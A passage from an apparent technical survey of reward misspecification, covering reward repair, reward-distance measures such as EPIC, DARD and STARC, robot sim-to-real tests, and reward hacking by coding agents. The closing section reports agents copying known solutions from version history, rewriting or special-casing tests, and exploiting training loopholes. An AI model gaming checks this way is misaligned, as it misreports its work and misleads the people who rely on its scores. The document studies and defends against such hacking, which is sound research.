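Since 2025, researchers have put more effort into correcting rewards and generating them automatically. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) object that inverse reward design assumes the proxy reward already produces near-optimal behaviour in training. This assumption might fail if, for instance, a reward for average traffic speed led cars to block a motorway's on-ramps.

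Their method, PBRR, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction to it. It trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, fits the correction and repeats. The correction stays small where the written reward already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one. On a set of tasks known for misleading rewards, PBRR matched or beat the alternatives and needed substantially fewer preferences, which the researchers simulated. It corrects the faults that appear in the environment where it collects preferences, so a change to that environment, such as a new fire door, may require repeating the process.

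Language models can also write the reward. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found that a model given an extremely detailed description of the true reward often wrote a reward no better aligned with it than one written with no description. They used Gemini 3, so newer models may do better.

In their alternative, EARS, language models write only the features, such as the share of a population in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown. A person or another model then compares the feature totals of imagined outcomes, and the algorithm fits the weights to these comparisons. In tests on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway driving, the resulting rewards ranked behaviours much more like the true reward than directly written rewards did.

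The imagined outcomes don't have to be possible in any particular environment, which may keep facts about the dynamics out of the reward. For example, someone could say how many steps of delay are worth one disturbance in the reading room without knowing which doors are open. But the researchers scored EARS's rewards on behaviour from the same environments, so they haven't tested whether those rewards still work when the dynamics change.

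Other systems generate reward code. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write code that explains expert demonstrations. A developer can read the code and look for a bonus that depends on the old floor plan. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) and Mo's *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also estimate uncertainty, but they use it to make the search for good reward code more efficient. An agent trained on the final code has no more reason to be cautious in a new building than one trained on a handwritten reward.

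### What the inference costs and assumes

Inverse reward design requires a lot of computation because computing Z means solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written. Mindermann and colleagues reduce the computation by considering only the few rewards in each question and planning for them in advance. He and Dragan compare 500 candidate rewards in 64 environments, so each proposal requires solving 32,000 planning problems. This took four minutes with a fast planner and a simple model of the car. They say that running ordinary reinforcement learning for each problem instead would be intractable.

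The method also needs features that can express the task. In the slip example, suppose the designer writes a penalty of 0.2 at a slip probability of 0.10, and the agent considers all possible penalties for contact with a bad state. It infers that the true penalty is probably above 0.16, plans for a heavy penalty, and still takes a2 when the slip probability rises to 0.12. This is better than optimizing the literal reward. At 0.30, where no penalty makes a2 best, the agent would also need a feature that records past contacts.

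The model of the designer is harder to fix. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many experts wrote rewards that were valid in some layouts but not in others. But 17% of the final rewards failed even in the easiest layout, and inference from those rewards would start from bad evidence. Most experts (83%) chose numbers by ranking how good each state is, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which made drinking water indefinitely the optimal policy. An agent that used the inverse reward design formula to interpret this reward would conclude that its designer probably wanted it to stay at the water.

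Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work. Watching the trained agent should help a designer notice them, but the experts in the study had to train at least three agents before submitting their rewards.

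## Testing whether a reward will survive a changed environment

Training an agent on a reward and watching it shows only what behavior the reward makes optimal in one environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

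A developer can look for such faults by measuring how far the reward is from a trusted one, which doesn't require training an agent, or by changing the environment, retraining the agent and checking how it behaves.

### Three distances between rewards

A useful distance between two rewards converts each to a standard, or canonical, form before comparing them, and ignores scale. Subtracting one reward from the other is a poor comparison because doubling a reward changes its numbers but not its ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate point out that two rewards can also be arbitrarily close together and still rank policies in opposite orders, if both are close to zero.

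Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its canonical form removes potential shaping:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

S and S' are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently of each other and of the dynamics. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen mix of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly anticorrelated.

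*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) objects that this formula includes moves that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward is likely to be wrong about these moves because its training data contained nothing like them. The paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses nearly the same formula but draws the next states from an approximate model of the environment.

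Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for one given set of dynamics. The canonical form must also remove S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy π and use

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

which is the advantage of action a under π. STARC scales each table of advantages to the same size and measures the distance between the two tables. Half the Euclidean distance gives a number between 0 and 1.

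The canonical forms are simpler for state rewards:

| Distance | What it needs to know of the dynamics | Canonical form of r(s) |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Nothing | γ × (reward in the next state − average reward over all states) |
| DARD | An approximate transition model | γ × (reward in the next state − average reward after a random action in s) |
| STARC | The dynamics of the environment in question, or samples from it | Advantage of each action under a fixed policy |

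Much of the objection to EPIC does not apply to state rewards, because r(s) takes no next state as input and EPIC therefore can't evaluate it on an impossible transition. EPIC can still evaluate r(s) in states that the training data never reached.

### The three rooms before and after an edit

The earlier example with three rooms shows how the distances differ. Playing safe leads to the plain room, which has a reward of 0.4, while gambling leads to the good room or the bad room with equal probability. The true reward is 1 in the good room and 0 in the bad room, and the learned reward swaps these two values. The edit raises the probability that a gamble reaches the good room from 50% to 70%.

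We compute STARC using a policy π that chooses between the two actions at random. All rooms offer the same choices, so the values of any two rooms differ only by the difference in their rewards. Before the edit, gambling is worth 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.09 more than playing safe under either reward. Both rewards therefore give gambling an advantage of 0.045 and playing safe an advantage of −0.045 in every room, so the STARC distance between them is 0.

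After the edit, gambling is worth 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.27 more under the true reward and 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.09 less under the learned one. Once scaled to the same size, the two tables of advantages are exact opposites, and the distance is 1.

| Chance that a gamble reaches the good room | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

The EPIC figures give every room equal weight, and the DARD figures use the transitions of an agent that acts at random.

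STARC is correct for both the original and the edited dynamics, since the two rewards rank all policies the same way before the edit and in reverse order after it. But a developer who computed STARC only for the original dynamics would not detect the reversal. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing it with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will be evaluated, which requires knowing the edit or being able to sample from the new environment.

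EPIC gives a warning before the edit, but it would give the same warning if the edit were never made. DARD does no better here, despite its transition model, because it compares the rewards outcome by outcome and doesn't account for the good and bad rooms always coming as an even mixture.

### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose an agent optimises R_B when the true reward is R_A. Gleave and colleagues prove that its loss of true return is at most

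16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K allows for transitions that the two optimal policies make more often than they occur in the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of actions times the square of the number of states, whatever the dynamics. One small distance therefore limits the loss under every possible edit.

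But the bound can be very loose. Suppose gambles are even again, the good and bad rooms have rewards of 1 and 0 under both functions, and the plain room has a true reward of 0.49 and a learned reward of 0.51. The EPIC distance is only 0.012. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound on the loss is about 21, although no policy can earn more than 10. The actual loss is 0.09, because the agent chooses the plain room for 0.49 per step when gambling would earn 0.50.

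The STARC distance between these two rewards is 1, because the learned reward again ranks all policies in reverse. Skalse and colleagues measure loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and here the agent loses the whole gap. They argue that this share is what matters in practice, and prove that EPIC can't bound it. In this example, though, the absolute loss seems the better guide, since the choice of policy hardly changes the return.

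Every STARC distance bounds the worst relative loss from above and below, up to constant factors, so the worst loss is small if and only if the distance is small. EPIC gives no lower bound, as the three-room example showed before the edit. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower bound that holds for all dynamics, because optimizing the wrong reward causes no loss in an environment where the agent's actions have no effect.

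Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD's formula can still include impossible transitions, because it draws one next state from the wrong starting point. This problem, too, affects only rewards that depend on the next state.

### How well the distances predict performance

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the maze from the AIRL experiments. They learned rewards in the original maze, then trained new agents on each reward both there and in a maze with the wall moved. They scored the agents by the true reward and averaged the returns over nine training runs.

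| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

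Learned rewards with a small EPIC distance led to good performance in both mazes. But every reward that failed in the new maze had already failed in the original one, so the experiment didn't test whether EPIC can detect a reward that works in the original maze but fails once the wall moves. A small gridworld example in the same paper comes closer to testing this, using two rewards, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds but different ones when the agent may slip off a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

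The researchers designed Mirage to make the distances misleading. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. An agent acting at random rarely reaches that spot, so in data from such an agent, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than either of the well-learned rewards does. Adding the movements of an expert, who gets around the wall, reveals the difference. This matters for edits because they often lead agents to places they rarely visited before. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) develops another distance for data that cover few transitions.

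Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC on learned rewards in two simulated environments. In one, an agent had to avoid bouncing balls. Agents trained on a reward learned from labels did as well as agents trained on the true reward with shaping, but the learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD. The researchers had deliberately chosen inputs that made the learned reward unreliable on impossible moves, which favours DARD. In the other environment, the agent controlled a robot arm. EPIC rated a reward whose agents scored 33 as closer to the true reward than one whose agents scored 82, while DARD ranked the two correctly.

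"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" recommends DARD where the dynamics are unlikely to change much between learning and use, which limits its value for testing a reward against changes to the environment. DARD also works poorly when all the transitions available in a state have nearly the same reward, as with robots that act in very short time steps, because the comparison then picks up noise in the learned reward.

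Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. STARC had an advantage because it used the exact dynamics in which the researchers measured the loss, whereas EPIC is designed to work without them. STARC is also harder to estimate from samples. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked five rewards in the expected order.

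If a developer knows how the dynamics will change, STARC with the changed dynamics is the most informative of the three. Otherwise, EPIC with broad coverage is safer, though it produces false alarms.

### Why a distance can't test the task itself

All three distances compare a reward with a reference reward, so they can test reward transfer but not task robustness. In the slip example, the reward with a penalty of 0.2 has a distance of 0 from itself under every slip probability. Yet at a slip probability of 0.12, an agent that maximizes this reward goes through the bad state every time.

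A designer could compare the reward with one that works at 0.12, such as one with a penalty of 1, but finding that second reward already requires knowing what the agent should do after the edit. Once the designer has found the second reward, they could use it instead.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that when no trusted reward exists, developers could learn rewards by several methods and look for a cluster of similar ones, which are more likely to be right. This helps against errors specific to one method. It helps less if all the rewards were learned from the same environment, since they may then contain the same error about a locked door.

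### Editing the environment and retraining

The direct test of task robustness has three steps:

1. Edit the dynamics and leave the reward function as written.
2. Train a new agent on that reward in the edited environment.
3. Score the agent by a measure of the task that doesn't come from the reward.

In the slip example, the third step means counting contacts with bad states, which takes far fewer episodes than detecting the small drop in average return. If the agent were still taking a2 at a slip probability of 0.12, the chance of five contacts in five episodes would be about 1 in 40,000.

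The test's result depends on which edits the designer chooses. At a slip probability of 0.11, the agent still takes a2 and the reward looks fine, so the designer should try a range of values.

A poor result may also come from the training rather than the reward. In *The Open Ant* (2026), a four-legged robot that learns directly on hardware learned poorly with a reward scale of 1.0 and reliably with a larger one. The scale doesn't change the task, but it changes the relative weight of the training algorithm's bonus for randomness. Training a second agent in the edited environment on a reward known to work there helps separate the two causes. In the moved-wall maze, the second agent was trained on the true reward.

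Fu and colleagues' maze and ant tests follow the first two steps, but they score the agent by the hidden true reward, so they test reward transfer. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses an independent measure, scoring safety in small grid worlds separately from the reward the agent observes. Leading language models earned high rewards while doing poorly on the hidden safety objective, and reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

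### Robots: new physics, and often a new reward

Robotics offers many examples of changed dynamics, because developers usually train robots in simulation before running them on hardware. But when they move to hardware, they often also adjust the reward or leave the policy unchanged.

*PhySA* (2026) reports running a trained humanoid policy in a different physics engine while keeping the body and task the same. The policy's movements were 2.2% less smooth, which is within the noise. In a second test, the researchers changed both the simulator and the robot's body, and they acknowledge that they can't attribute the result to either change alone.

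The same paper describes how a reward can change without anyone editing its formula. The size of its smoothness term at each step depends on the simulator's internal time step, so using the same formula in another simulator can change how much smoothness counts relative to the rest of the reward.

In *Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Lunar Gravity* (2025), researchers scaled their rewards with gravity and obtained working controllers for both Earth and lunar conditions, in simulation and on the real robot. Scaling might be necessary because holding a given posture takes about a sixth of the torque on the Moon, so a penalty on squared torque would shrink to about a thirty-sixth of its value on Earth.

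*Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) uses one reward for its simulation results and a smoother one for policies that will fly real drones. The smoother reward puts less weight on removing small tracking errors, a change the researchers found important for reliable flight.

In *RoboStep* (2026), policies trained in a reconstructed simulation succeeded in 36.8% of attempts there and 25.0% on the real robot. Policies that weren't given the current step of the task fell from 25.3% to 16.7%. Both kept about two thirds of their success rate, so the step information raised success rates in both settings but hardly made the policies more robust to the move from simulation to the real robot.

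*TwinBridge* (2026) comes closest to an edit-and-retrain test. It trains a predictor of task progress in a digital copy of a laboratory, then freezes the predictor and uses it to reward further learning on the real robot. The predictions enter the reward through potential-based shaping, which should limit the damage when they are wrong.

| Case | Dynamics changed | Reward changed | Policy retrained after the change |
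|---|---|---|---|
| PhySA, new physics engine | Yes | No | No |
| Lunar gravity | Yes | Yes, scaled with gravity | Yes |
| Multirotor drones | Yes | Yes, made smoother | In simulation only |
| RoboStep | Yes | No | No |
| TwinBridge | Yes, and the camera images | No | Yes, on the real robot |

The two cases without retraining measure how well a policy performs after the dynamics change, so they provide little evidence about the reward. Where both the reward and the dynamics changed, the new reward's success doesn't show how well the old one would have worked under the new dynamics.

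### Language-model agents: the same tests, different access

Reward and dynamics are more cleanly separated with coding agents. An agent reads and edits files by issuing commands, and a program then runs tests on the final files. This grading works much like a state reward because it depends on the final code, not on how the agent produced it. If a developer deletes the project's version history, the dynamics change because a command that used to display the human solution no longer does, but the tests stay the same.

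Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a test in which the coding company Cursor changed the environment of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems that people have already solved. Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to gmagazine's summary. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the leak of existing solutions through such channels "solution contamination". Epoch AI takes the same precautions as standard practice in its own tests, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

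In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so that an agent could pass only by cheating, and varied the agent's access to those tests. With full access, GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these impossible tasks. Hiding the tests brought the models' cheating rates close to zero but also lowered their scores on the ordinary benchmark. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from rewriting them, but agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer.

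Hiding the tests changes both what the agent can see and what it can do. It also makes cheating hard, since an agent can't easily satisfy a contradictory test it hasn't seen. The low rate therefore doesn't show that the models had become less willing to cheat.

Access to tests can also raise scores legitimately. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) let agents see the tests for earlier requests while they worked on a new one. This raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points, whether the models built on code written by people or by agents. The tests helped the models preserve existing behaviour and showed them naming conventions.

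None of these three studies retrained the models after changing their access, so they measure how a fixed policy behaves in a new environment. Changing only the instructions can have as large an effect. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on another set of tasks from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt while keeping the tests and tools the same. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models exploited a loophole nearly every time during training, when the prompt described it, but almost never after the researchers removed the description.

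Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models separately with and without a loophole. In one version, they left the answer check unchanged but leaked the answer into the problem, for example disguised as an identification number. The model learned to copy the leaked answer and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. In another version, they changed the reward by altering the check to accept any negative number. *SimHack* (2026) also changes the reward, because its formula gives full reward for passing either the real tests or a weaker check.

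| Case | What changed | Grading changed | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Version history and internet access | No | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | Access to the tests | No | No |
| Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA) | Access to earlier tests | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, leaked answer | Information in the problem | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, altered check | The answer check | Yes | Yes |
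| SimHack | The answer check | Yes | Yes |

Retraining matters because an agent can learn to use whatever loopholes remain. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The agent had found the solutions in the version history. After the team removed that history, a review of the agent's work revealed several more layers of exploits. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents copied solutions from the version history, build files and parallel source directories, and the researchers removed all of these sources.

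According to the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, closing loopholes through simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing task success.

The score alone can miss most cases in which an agent earns its reward without solving the task. *Truthgate* (2026), which repeats the impossible-task test on three Claude 5.5 models, therefore keeps its hidden checks and a signed log of the agent's commands out of the agent's reach. Cursor had a separate program review the agent's work without access to the pass/fail result. It found that Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known solution in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. The score had counted these the same as solutions the model worked out itself. Sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could still pass most of those tasks without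 the leak.
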